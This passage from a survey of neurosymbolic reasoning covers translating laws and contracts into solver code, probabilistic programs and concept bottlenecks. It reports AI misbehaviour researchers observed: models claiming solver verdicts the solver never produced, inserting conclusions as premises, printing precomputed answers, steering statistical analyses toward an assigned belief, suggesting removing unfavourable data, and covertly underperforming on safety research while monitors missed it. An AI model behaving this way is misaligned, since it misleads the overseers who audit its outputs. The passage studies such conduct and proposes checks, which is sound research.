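*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. The language model splits a question into simpler ones in plain English and writes code to answer them. Ordinary software then runs the code. To determine whether a pear would sink in water, the model writes down the densities of a pear and of water, and the program compares them.

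With Codex, an older OpenAI model, the system was more accurate than ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten datasets. On grade-school math problems, it scored 72.3%, compared with 63.3% for chain of thought. When Codex wrote the program but worked out the result itself instead of running the program, accuracy on these problems fell by 50.8 percentage points. Current models are far better at arithmetic and would probably lose much less accuracy.

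The exception was StrategyQA, whose questions often depend more on knowing facts than on reasoning from them. The system scored 63.0% there, and chain of thought scored 72.5%. On the questions that only chain of thought got right, 29% of the system's errors were syntax errors in the code.

A program can also reach a right answer from wrong facts. Crowd workers judged the reasoning completely correct for only two thirds of the right answers on StrategyQA. In one case, the model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its reasoning listed Afghanistan and India as parts of Pakistan.

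Lyu and colleagues guarantee only that the answer follows from the program, and they describe the translation stage as "still opaque". The reasoning in *Logic-LM* (2023), a similar system for logic problems, is likewise faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

### Programs that run but misstate the problem

The benefit law in the earlier example requires contributions for at least a year. A model might translate the law as

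eligible = out of work AND no regular income AND months paid ≥ 12.

Suppose an applicant has paid for 14 months in total but never for more than nine months in a row, and the program grants the benefit. If the law requires 12 consecutive months, the decision is wrong, even though the program runs without an error and the answer follows from the program's rules.

*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) and similar work report two figures, the share of programs that run and the accuracy of those that do. *Draft-and-Prune* uses them to separate faulty code from faulty translation. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) points out that parsers and theorem provers can't detect errors of meaning, so researchers use the accuracy of the final answers as a substitute. This measure misses wrong programs that happen to give the right answer.

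Results on artificial problems can also overstate how well models translate. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) found that GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 translated accurately when the sentences followed clear logical templates, but their accuracy dropped sharply on problems that people had written, where the logic is often implicit.

### Translating contracts

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested translation into logical formulas on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. For each clause, the system had to decide whether a given statement must be true, must be false or could be either. A solver called Z3 can determine this from the formulas. For example, if the clause and the opposite of the statement can't both be true, the statement must be true.

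The researchers compared three methods. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it translated the text into formulas and reported a verdict itself, although the prompt told it to get the verdict from the Z3 solver. In the third, Z3 actually ran the formulas. Always choosing the most common verdict would score 48%.

| Model | Direct answer | Model reports the verdict | Z3 computes the verdict | Invalid code after three repairs |
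|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Z3 scored lower than the model's own verdict in every row, partly because invalid code counts as a wrong answer. But the result for Claude is doubtful, because the paper's breakdown of Claude's errors adds up to about 12% with Z3 and 20% without it, which would make Z3 more accurate.

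The models' reported verdicts are also a problem for an auditor. The models reported verdicts that Z3 did not produce in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% if invalid code is excluded). Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". A lawyer who saw the formulas followed by a verdict would reasonably assume that a solver had derived the verdict from them.

Many of the solver's errors came from assumptions that the contract leaves unstated. For example, one clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. This limits the recipient to purposes stated in the agreement if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, but the clause doesn't establish that it does. People also found such cases difficult, and two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

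The models sometimes made the opposite mistake and added assumptions with no basis in the text. For example, one model translated a clause about returning materials and included obligations that continue after the contract ends, though the clause mentions none.

### Changing the premises to complete a proof

A model that has to prove something might distort the translation to make the proof work. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems. The models wrote their premises and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

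The researchers found no systematic distortion when the models wrote the translation and proof together. When the models couldn't find a proof, they usually reported this rather than forcing one. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs passed Lean's checks. Without instructions to prove a particular answer, the models correctly answered 85% to 87% of the problems in one dataset and 70% to 72% in the other.

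The researchers then split the work into two stages and told the models not to change the translation while writing the proof. GPT-5 added invented premises in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers analyzed further, the new premise was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this, but it made mistakes in the original translation.

In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs another premise, that the last summer Olympics were in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise about Tokyo as one about the last Olympics, which made the proof trivial. GPT-5 translated it correctly but couldn't complete the proof, and it added the conclusion as a premise, though its final answer was still "uncertain".

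Software can catch GPT-5's change by comparing the premises before and after the proof, and it could reject any proof that changes them. This comparison can't catch DeepSeek-R1's mistake, because the premises stayed the same. Another language model that checked the translations also missed it.

### Programs that already contain the answer

Running a program outside the model achieves little if the program just prints an answer that the model already worked out. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) checks 2,000 outputs from three reasoning models for such programs. The tasks included scheduling meetings and solving logic puzzles, and the models had instructions to leave the solving to the program.

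In 85% of the outputs, the model still tried to solve the problem in its written reasoning, and most of these attempts reached a complete answer. The program usually solved the problem again from scratch. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran (9%) took something from the model's earlier answer, and 47 of these only printed that answer.

When the earlier answer is right, testing a program's output can't reveal whether the program solved the problem or only printed that answer. When the earlier answer was wrong, programs that solved the problem independently still got the right answer in 32% of 84 cases. None of the 19 programs that printed a wrong answer could correct it.

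Warning the models not to solve the problem themselves reduced such reasoning by only about a quarter. When the researchers instead hid the details by replacing names and times with placeholders such as "Person1" and "T1", the models did 97% less of it, with no loss of accuracy. Software filled in the real values when the program ran. The researchers tested this with only two models and two scheduling tasks.

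A benefits office could do something similar by having the model translate the law into a program before it sees any applicant's file. The program then couldn't contain a decision about a particular person. The model could still favor an outcome when it read the file to supply the values, as it could in BIRD, which also keeps the case out of its first steps.

### Checking a translation

An independent translation can expose some errors. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a fixed grammar to derive a second formula from the same sentence, and Z3 checks whether it is equivalent to the model's formula. *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes another method, which translates the formula into ordinary language and back again to check whether its meaning stays the same.

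Agreement between two translations is weaker evidence when both come from language models. *HyperLogic* (2026) uses two models as well as human reviewers, but warns that shared misreadings may remain. Programs can also repeat the model's misreading. In tests by Amonkar and colleagues, 37 of the 84 independent programs printed the same wrong answer that the model had reached in its reasoning.

Wang and colleagues propose using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its verdict. A lawyer would then accept or reject those assumptions. For the clause about the purpose of disclosure, the lawyer might only have to decide whether the agreement states that purpose. Wang and colleagues haven't tested this with lawyers, but it would make the verdict easier to contest because a person could see the missing assumption and dispute it.

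### Probabilistic programs

A probabilistic program includes random choices with stated probabilities, so it can express that a contribution record is probably complete, which ordinary logical formulas can't. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) proposed translating everyday language into such programs. In one simple method, software runs the program thousands of times, discards the runs that contradict the evidence and counts how often each outcome occurs in the rest.

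A program can repeat a step for as many months or employers as a file contains, whereas an ordinary Bayesian network has a fixed list of variables. Suppose a record clearly shows 11 months of contributions and has three unreadable months. The applicant needs 12 months in total, and the model estimates a 70% chance that each unreadable month was paid. If the program draws the three months separately, the probability of at least one payment is

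1 − 0.3³ = 0.973.

But if one employer paid for either all three months or none, the program should make a single draw, and the probability is 0.70. Both programs run without errors and use the same 70% estimate, so to find the mistake, a reviewer has to notice in the code that the draws are separate.

Newer systems consider many programs instead of one. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), a language model proposes programs that fit a set of examples, and a weighted set of these programs approximates the result of Bayes' rule. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) applies Bayesian reasoning to hypotheses written in a mix of language and code, and uses the method to model how people learn from evidence.

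The language model still strongly influences the answer in such systems. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* sets each program's initial probability by how likely the model is to write it. Two programs that do the same thing can therefore start with different probabilities, and a correct program that the model never generates gets no weight.

### What software calculates in BayesAgent

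A system can use the language of Bayesian networks and still leave most of the reasoning to the model. In Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *BayesAgent*, the network contains hidden variables, such as whether a retrieved explanation matches a picture. The division of work is as follows:

| Step | Performed by |
|---|---|
| Choose the hidden variables and the links between them | Language model |
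| Describe how each variable depends on the others | Language model, in words |
| Estimate the hidden variables for a question | Language model |
| Give a probability for each answer based on those estimates | Language model, in the same response |
| Average the answers' probabilities over several responses | Software |
| Combine the average with a count of the answers chosen | Software |
| Fit the weight given to the average | Software, using questions with known answers |

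The last two steps belong to an extended version of the system, which uses the formula

P(answer) = (number of responses choosing it + λ × average probability) / (number of responses + λ).

Suppose two of three responses choose answer A, the average probability for A is 0.6, and the weight λ is 2. The result is (2 + 2 × 0.6) / (3 + 2) = 0.64. Nafar and colleagues used the same kind of formula to combine a model's estimate with past cases. This calculation instead counts the model's own repeated answers, which add no new evidence about the question.

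The software never calculates the answer from the hidden variables. If a reviewer changes the probability of a match from 0.4 to 0.9, no formula updates the answer. The reviewer would have to give the model the new number and ask again, and the model might not use it.

BayesAgent improved calibration when Huang and colleagues tested it with Llama 3 8B on science questions that required information from several sources. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 8.65 percentage points for the best comparison method. For BayesAgent with three hidden variables, it was 1.67 points before the numerical correction and 1.05 points after it. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model's own answers in the structured format. BayesAgent's accuracy was about one percentage point higher than the comparison method's, and the correction didn't change it.

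In another test, the researchers gave the model 603 questions about pictures with correct explanations and 603 with shuffled explanations. The hidden variable identified 87% of the mismatches but wrongly flagged about 22% of the correct explanations. Its probability correlated with the probability of the answer, but the researchers didn't edit the variable to check whether the answer depended on it.

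### Training models to write executable graphs

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) describes small models trained to write their reasoning as a graph that software can execute. Each node is either a number from the problem or an operation on earlier nodes. If Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, one node divides 48 by 2 and another adds the result to 48. The software runs these operations and returns the total, 72.

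In the first of two training stages, the models learned to imitate reference graphs. For arithmetic problems, GPT-4o wrote these graphs, and the researchers checked that executing them gave the known answers. The last node had to be an operation, so that a graph couldn't just contain the answer as a number.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 attempts at each problem and learned to favor the ones with higher rewards. Arithmetic graphs earned points for three things:

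- Format. A valid graph earned 2 points and an invalid one lost 2.
- Result. A correct result earned 3 points, one within 10% earned 1, and one within 20% earned 0.5. Other results and graphs that didn't run lost between 0.5 and 2 points.
- Overlap. The graph earned a point for each value it shared with the reference graph.

Two of the five datasets required proofs instead of calculations. On these, the model earned points for using a valid format, choosing the right facts and connecting them as in the reference proof.

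The table gives average accuracy over the four models the researchers trained: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Falcon 3 3B and Qwen3 4B. The free-form columns show results for models that learned to reason in ordinary text, either from examples or through rewards for the right answer and format.

| Dataset | Graphs, examples only | Graphs, with rewards | Free-form, examples | Free-form, rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
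| GSM8k+ (math with redefined operators) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| iGSM (computer-generated arithmetic) | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| MATH (high-school competition problems) | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Entailment (science proofs) | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| ProofWriter (logic proofs) | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

Training with rewards improved the graphs on all five datasets. On every dataset except MATH, the resulting models also beat every other method tested, and their outputs were usually much shorter than those of models trained with rewards to reason in free form. On the two proof datasets, an output counted as correct only if its whole proof matched the reference. This criterion favors a method that rewards such matches during training.

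On MATH, the graph method did worse than even models trained to write an answer without any reasoning, which scored 0.26. Senatorov and colleagues partly blame memorization, since free-form methods can reproduce solutions that the models saw before. The graph format may also be unsuitable, because the published prompt for creating graphs allows only six operations, such as addition and powers. Many competition problems require solving an equation or considering several cases, which the model would have to do before writing the graph.

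### A correct graph beside a wrong answer

The models had probably seen many of the original grade-school problems behind GSM8k+ during training. Senatorov and colleagues therefore kept the problems but changed the meanings of the four arithmetic operators, and stated the new definitions in the prompt. In one problem, a + b might mean a + b − 2, so 48 + 24 would be 70 instead of 72.

In a separate experiment, the models wrote an answer after the graph. They earned 3 points if this answer was correct and another 3 if it matched the result of executing the graph. After training, Qwen's graphs gave the correct result for 44.3% of the problems, but only 0.2% of its written answers were correct. 42.0% of the written answers matched the answers to the original problems.

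The model could produce a correct graph just by connecting the right quantities, as in the original problem, because the software then applied the new operators. The model had to apply them itself to write the correct answer, and it almost never did.

Senatorov and colleagues conclude that Qwen wrote down memorized answers. Qwen may instead have used ordinary arithmetic, which would give the same numbers. Changing the quantities in each problem as well as the operators would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the written answer didn't come from the calculation that produced the correct result. A model can produce a correct graph and reach its answer by a separate route, even in the same response.

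Training seems to have made this worse. With only two examples in its prompt, Qwen got 10.8% of its graphs and 21.2% of its written answers right. Training on reference graphs made its graphs much better but reduced correct written answers to 0.5%. Later training with rewards didn't help, perhaps because the model wrote so few correct answers that there was little to reinforce.

On the other datasets with written answers, the graphs and the answers were similarly accurate, with an average difference of only 0.2 percentage points on iGSM. But in the strict edit test from Somov and colleagues, the answers matched both the original and edited graphs in only 48.2% of cases. On GSM8k+, no model passed the test in any case. An institution that uses such a model should therefore execute the graph and discard the written answer.

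### What the structure can't represent

Running the calculation outside the model often reduces accuracy, as it did on StrategyQA and in the tool experiment by Somov and colleagues. On MATH, the graph method was 42 percentage points less accurate than free-form training with rewards.

Some tasks don't fit the format. Senatorov and colleagues note that their graphs may not suit open-ended or qualitative reasoning. Huang and colleagues had to leave out their numerical correction when BayesAgent gave feedback to doctors, because the correction needs a fixed list of possible answers.

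Other problems can be only partly expressed in the solver's language. Amonkar and colleagues describe a block-stacking task with a numerical limit that the planning language can't express. The model has to work out what the limit implies and write the result into the program, so the solver never checks that step.

The same could happen with a benefit law that lets officials waive the contribution requirement in cases of exceptional hardship. A programmer could add a true-or-false entry called "exceptional hardship", and the software would apply it correctly every time. But the language model would make the hardest judgment in the case when it filled in that entry, and the program would contain none of the model's reasons. It would be better for the program to stop at that entry and send the file to an official.

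## Hidden influences on what the model writes into the structure

When a single entry such as "exceptional hardship" can settle a case, an official at least knows which entry to check. A model can also steer a decision through several ordinary entries that each look reasonable. Unlike the memorized answers that Qwen wrote beside correct graphs, the resulting answer follows exactly from the structure, but the model may have chosen the entries to produce an answer it had already reached.

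### One network, two verdicts

Suppose a language model fills in the benefit network twice from the same file.

| Entry | First filling | Second filling |
|---|---|---|
| Out of work | 0.90 (the dismissal letter is signed and dated) | 0.75 (the letter is four months old, and the applicant may have found work since) |
| No regular income, if out of work | 0.80 (a friend is repaying a loan) | 0.60 (equal monthly payments look like wages) |
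| Sufficient contributions | 0.90 (gaps in records are often clerical errors) | 0.70 (the gaps may be unpaid months) |
| Probability of eligibility | 0.648 | 0.315 |

With the earlier threshold of one third, the first filling leads to a payment and the second to a refusal. A reviewer would struggle to call any of the six numbers wrong. Replacing any two entries in the first filling with those from the second still leaves the probability at 0.378 or higher, so the decision changes only if all three entries shift toward refusal.

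The second filling could come from a model that judged each document separately and happened to be cautious, or from one that decided to refuse first and then wrote numbers to match. Both would leave the same record, and neither a recalculation nor an edit test could distinguish them.

Models sometimes write a justification for an answer they were already leaning toward. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored one option. They trained probes on the models' internal activations to predict when a model would adopt the hinted answer and justify it without mentioning the hint. Probes using only activations from before the model wrote any reasoning did as well as a language model that read all of the reasoning.

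### A parallel from data analysis

Statistical analysis resembles filling in a scaffold, because an analyst makes a series of defensible choices and software turns them into a number. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether a prior belief steers those choices. They gave AI agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same survey data and asked them whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. In each agent's instructions, they included a short paragraph stating a belief for or against immigration and told the agent to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report.

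Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report positive effects, and those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report negative ones. The gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no real relationship with welfare attitudes.

The two groups' results were almost identical in the first round but diverged afterwards. In one comparison, two agents found nearly the same negative effect. One treated it as a finding, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and added adjustments. The results that agents reported at the end also tended to fit their assigned belief better than the average of their last round did.

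Across four research questions, another AI system reviewed 160 reported analyses and passed 137. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field examined 40 of the analyses, and for 31 of those, a majority of the reviewers found no major error. They saw a summary of the analysis the agent chose but not the 99 it had rejected, much as an official sees only one filled-in version of the network.

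The strength of the effect varies. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran about 5,000 analyses on three datasets. When they encouraged agents to search for confirmation, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher than when they described the hypothesis as implausible. Describing it as plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. Belief alone may have had a larger effect on Miao and colleagues' agents because those agents had ten rounds to react to their own results.

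*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports an even weaker effect. The researchers told two agents to choose the result closest to the hypothesis from among defensible analyses. One agent changed its verdicts but not its estimates, in one run by stretching the threshold for a significant result. The other agent's share of significant results in one direction fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. External execution with a fixed threshold would have stopped the first agent from stretching it, but wouldn't have helped if the estimates had changed.

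These agents could try again after getting their results, while a model filling in a scaffold usually writes each entry once. But a model that has access to the rule can work out what result three probabilities will produce without repeated attempts.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Researchers have measured hidden information in entries most precisely in concept bottleneck models, which are neural networks with two parts. The first part predicts named concepts from an input, such as "black wings" from a photograph of a bird. The second predicts the final label, such as the species, from those concepts alone. As with a scaffold, a person can change the answer by correcting a concept.

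In these models, leakage means that a predicted concept carries more information about the label than the true concept does. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male. The model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helps the prediction but is unrelated to age.

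Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

leakage = [information(entry, label) − information(true concept, label)] / uncertainty(label).

A negative result counts as zero. The simplest example has two true-or-false concepts, and the label is true if at least one of them is true.

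Suppose each concept is true half the time, independently of the other. The true value of concept 1 removes about 38% of the uncertainty about the label. Now suppose a model writes 0.9 for concept 1 when it is true, 0.1 when both concepts are false, and 0.4 when only concept 2 is true. Rounding these numbers always gives the correct value of concept 1, so the concept would pass an accuracy test. But the label is true whenever the number is above 0.1 and false otherwise, so the number removes all the uncertainty about the label, and the leakage is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

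This can make a correct edit harmful. If only concept 2 is true, the model writes 0.4 for concept 1. A reviewer changes the value to 0 because concept 1 is false. If the second part of the model has learned to rely on that value, it now predicts that the label is false, although concept 2 makes it true.

Parisini and colleagues found this pattern in trained models. Two networks that classified images of colored shapes both scored 100% on concepts and labels. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one network still performed as well as the true concepts allow, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

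The researchers also identified several causes of leakage. It increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when concepts were missing from the list, and it usually increased when the second part of the model was too simple to represent the true rule. In both cases, a model can improve its predictions by storing the missing information in the concepts it does have. Numbers with many possible values leave more room for this than yes-or-no entries do.

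In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) define leakage slightly differently, as how much the entries add to predictions of the label once all the true concepts are known. In the OR example, this measure gives zero, because the two true concepts already determine the label. It would detect the basketball team, which none of the true concepts reveals. They tested the measure mainly on artificial data, where they could control the amount of leakage, and the estimates usually moved in the expected direction.

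The two groups also treat yes-or-no entries differently. Parisini and colleagues consider them free of leakage when a separate network learns the concepts without seeing the label. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found weaker leakage even in yes-or-no concepts. The second view seems safer for a language model, because a model given the whole file could mark borderline items "true" whenever it favors the applicant.

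### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage is often a mistake because real lists of concepts are rarely complete. If "scales" is missing from a list of animal features, a model limited to the list will struggle to recognize reptiles. The paper defends what it calls benign leakage, where the extra information covers what the list leaves out and remains separate from the part of each concept that a person edits.

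Espinosa Zarlenga trains models with an added penalty for wrong answers when all the concepts are set to their true values. One such model, with 22 named concepts for birds and 500 unnamed numbers, identified 73% of species correctly, compared with 48% for a model designed to prevent leakage. Both predicted the concepts about equally well, and correcting concepts still improved the first model's answers. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species.

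This shows that leakage doesn't have to make corrections unreliable. But the extra 25 points of accuracy presumably came from the unnamed numbers, and a reviewer can't dispute a number without a name. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial but considers them useful. Partial explanations may be enough for identifying birds, but an applicant who loses a benefit needs to be able to contest the reason for the decision. A scaffold could instead include an entry for "other considerations", which a person would have to approve whenever it affects the result.

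### Measured shifts in language-model entries

Applying these results to prompted language models is an inference. A concept bottleneck model leaks because training it to predict correct labels pushes useful information into the concepts. A language model that fills in a form usually hasn't been trained on that form, but it could still leak because it processes the whole file and may have information about what the entries are for. The trained argument scorer in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* is closer to a concept bottleneck model, since it learned from correct verdicts. Measuring leakage in either case requires the true value of each entry, which a benefits office often doesn't have.

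Researchers can still hold the evidence fixed, vary something irrelevant and check whether an entry changes. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, using a game that has an exact Bayesian answer. One urn contains mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. A model sees one chip from an unknown urn, and another participant reports the color of a second chip. The model must state how reliable this report is before estimating which urn the chips came from.

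The reliability entry determines how much the report changes the probability. If the red urn is 70% red and both urns are equally likely beforehand, a report of "red" with a reliability of 0.8 raises the probability of the red urn from 50% to 62%. With a reliability of 0.5, the probability stays at 50%.

Only the description of the participant varied. With high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna set the reliability to exactly 0.5, which gives the participant's report no weight, for 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. Its other reliability values were slightly higher for Black participants (0.85 compared with 0.81), so an auditor who left out the 0.5s would have found a small advantage for them.

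The written reasons didn't reveal the effect. For one Black professor, Luna wrote that it did not adjust reliability for race, gender or profession, and then entered 0.5. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 never ignored a report, and GPT-5.6 Terra ignored white participants somewhat more often than Black ones. The models combined the evidence themselves in this game, but software doing that step would have used the same 0.5.

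A preferred answer can also shift a model's probabilities. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate outcomes such as how a conversation would end, then told them that either the user or a third person believed in a particular outcome. The third person served as a control, because anyone's opinion may be weak evidence. The user's belief raised the log-odds that models gave the outcome by an average of 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.40 for GPT-4o mini and 1.16 for a very small Llama model. For Haiku and GPT-4o mini, only about 0.07 log-odds of the increase was due to the belief being the user's own.

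A small shift can change the decision if it affects every entry. Suppose a model gives the three benefit conditions probabilities of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.70. The probability of eligibility is then 0.37, so the office pays. If an official's remark that the applicant probably doesn't qualify lowered each entry by 0.15 in log-odds, the entries would fall to 0.72, 0.67 and 0.67. The probability of eligibility would then be 0.32, and the office would refuse.

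Studies of models as graders found similar effects. *Context Over Content* (2026) told models the consequences of their verdicts, and they became more lenient or stayed the same in 58 of 72 comparisons. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models favored answers labeled as human-written over those labeled as model-written, and never mentioned the labels in their justifications. Both studies measured overall verdicts rather than individual entries in a structure.

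*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined the scores that 12 models gave for different traits of an essay. Scores for organization and style, for example, should be related because good writers tend to do well on both. After the researchers used a statistical model to account for this, an average correlation of 0.26 remained, a sign of the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every score. For human raters, the remaining correlation was near zero on one set of essays and around 0.26 on another.

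These shifts need not be deliberate, but a model could also misreport entries on purpose. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that monitoring mostly missed it.

### Fixing the structure in advance

If the structure is fixed before a case arrives, as in BIRD, the model cannot choose factors to suit a verdict. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a grading system that first turns a rubric into a locked specification. The model must then support its scores with evidence from the text, and software adjusts the results to match human scoring. The system agreed with human graders more closely than other methods did in most tests.

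Even when the structure is fixed, the model can still vary what it writes into it. Miao and colleagues specified in advance which quantity their agents should estimate, and similar gaps between opposing beliefs remained. Bertran and colleagues had also fixed the quantity in all their tests.

The structure also has to specify how to resolve trade-offs. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave six open models exact comparisons of two answers on five criteria. An answer could win only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When each answer was better on something, the models had to reply that the result was undetermined, but they still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of these conflicts. In all 577 cases where a model kept its choice after the researchers swapped the answers' order, it had chosen the answer that was better on more criteria, although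 the instructions banned majority voting.

These models answered without written reasoning. Three models that could reason before answering broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But when the researchers gave no rule for settling the trade-off, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a verdict without stating the assumption behind it in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

### Filling each entry in a separate context

Another safeguard is to ask for each entry in a new conversation, so that the model can't adjust one entry to fit the others. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested an early version of this, in which a model answered each sub-question in a separate context. The reasoning was more faithful, but accuracy was somewhat lower than with ordinary chain of thought.

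Separate calls are now common in automated grading. The grading framework *Autorubric* (2026) scores each criterion in its own call so that the criteria don't influence each other, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does the same in its main tests because of the halo effect.

Despite their benefit, separate calls may make a model's judgments less accurate. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested 12 models that judged answers in several languages, either with a separate call for each criterion or with one call for all the criteria. When the models also had to explain their judgments, separate calls lowered the average F1 by 3.0 points out of 100. Without explanations, the difference was only 0.2 points. Asking for explanations improved the judgments in joint calls but worsened them in separate calls. An institution that uses separate calls and wants a reason for every entry, as most auditors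 would, therefore faces the larger loss.

These scores measure accuracy, not independence. If the human labels also contain a halo effect, joint calls could score higher partly because they reproduce it.

Separate contexts also block only some influences. Each call might still include the whole file, so an irrelevant surname could shift every entry in the same direction. The office could limit each call to the relevant documents, but then the model might read the bank statements without the letter that explains the loan.

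### Hiding the question and irrelevant details

A model that isn't shown the final question can't tailor its entries to a particular verdict. For the contributions entry, the prompt can ask how many months the record shows without mentioning that a benefit depends on the answer. The evidence for withholding the question is indirect and comes from the studies in which stating a belief or consequence changed the answers.

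The evidence on hiding personal details is better. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compares each model's answers on 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, when the text included the person's race and gender and when it left them out. The table shows the average gap in log-odds.

| What the researchers did | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
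|---|---|---|
| Gave race and gender without further instructions | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Told the model not to discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Told it to ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Asked what it would decide if it didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Added a version without them to the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but each one moved individual answers further from the blinded answers. Arnold and colleagues had a similar result when they told models to treat the participant's description as irrelevant. The models then ignored 63% to 93% of reports in every group.

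The details can't affect the answer if the question is asked in a new conversation that leaves them out. Software or a person should remove them, rather than the model. When Christian and Mazor let the models question a fresh copy of themselves and told them to ignore race and gender, a third of GPT-4.1's requests and 78% of Qwen's still contained gendered pronouns. Addresses, schools and first names can also hint at a person's background. In the benefit example, the office could replace the applicant's name with a case number, but it couldn't remove details that the law makes relevant, such as age in some schemes.

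### Comparing entries with other raters and with outcomes

Another check is to have people fill in the same structure without seeing the model's version, but ordinary disagreement can look like bias. Pan and colleagues showed this with human ratings of pairs of AI answers. They applied one exact rule to each person's scores on separate criteria, and the result contradicted that person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they applied it to the average of other people's scores instead, the result contradicted the person's preference in 28.8%. The rule was the same both times, so the difference came entirely from the scores.

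The 0.6% is ambiguous too. People may have derived their preferences from their scores, or they may have chosen a favorite and scored it higher on everything. Either way, their scores would match their preferences.

An office could check whether the model's entries are lower than the raters' in refused cases. But even an unbiased model would show some of this pattern, because entries that are too low by chance make a refusal more likely. A cleaner test is to run the same file twice, with a note saying that the office expects to refuse the applicant in one run and to pay in the other. The entries should differ no more than between two runs with the same note. Changing only the applicant's surname between runs tests in the same way whether an irrelevant attribute affects the entries.

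Some entries can also be compared with facts that emerge later. In a longer version of the urn game, Arnold and colleagues scored the reliability entry over twelve rounds and told the model after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black and white participants was below 0.02 in four of five configurations. Scoring the model without telling it whether the reports were true often made the results worse, and under that condition Luna, at low reasoning effort, ignored nearly every report.

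Such checks should run outside the conversation with the person who wants a result. According to *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), experimenters at a company hoped for positive findings, and in a number of sessions the agent suggested removing the data from unfavorable days. A benefits office could have a separate team compare the contribution entries with payment records that arrive after the decision. No later record will show whether a case involved "exceptional hardship", so the office would have to rely on officials who judge the file before they see the model's answer.

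## What human reviewers gain from the structure

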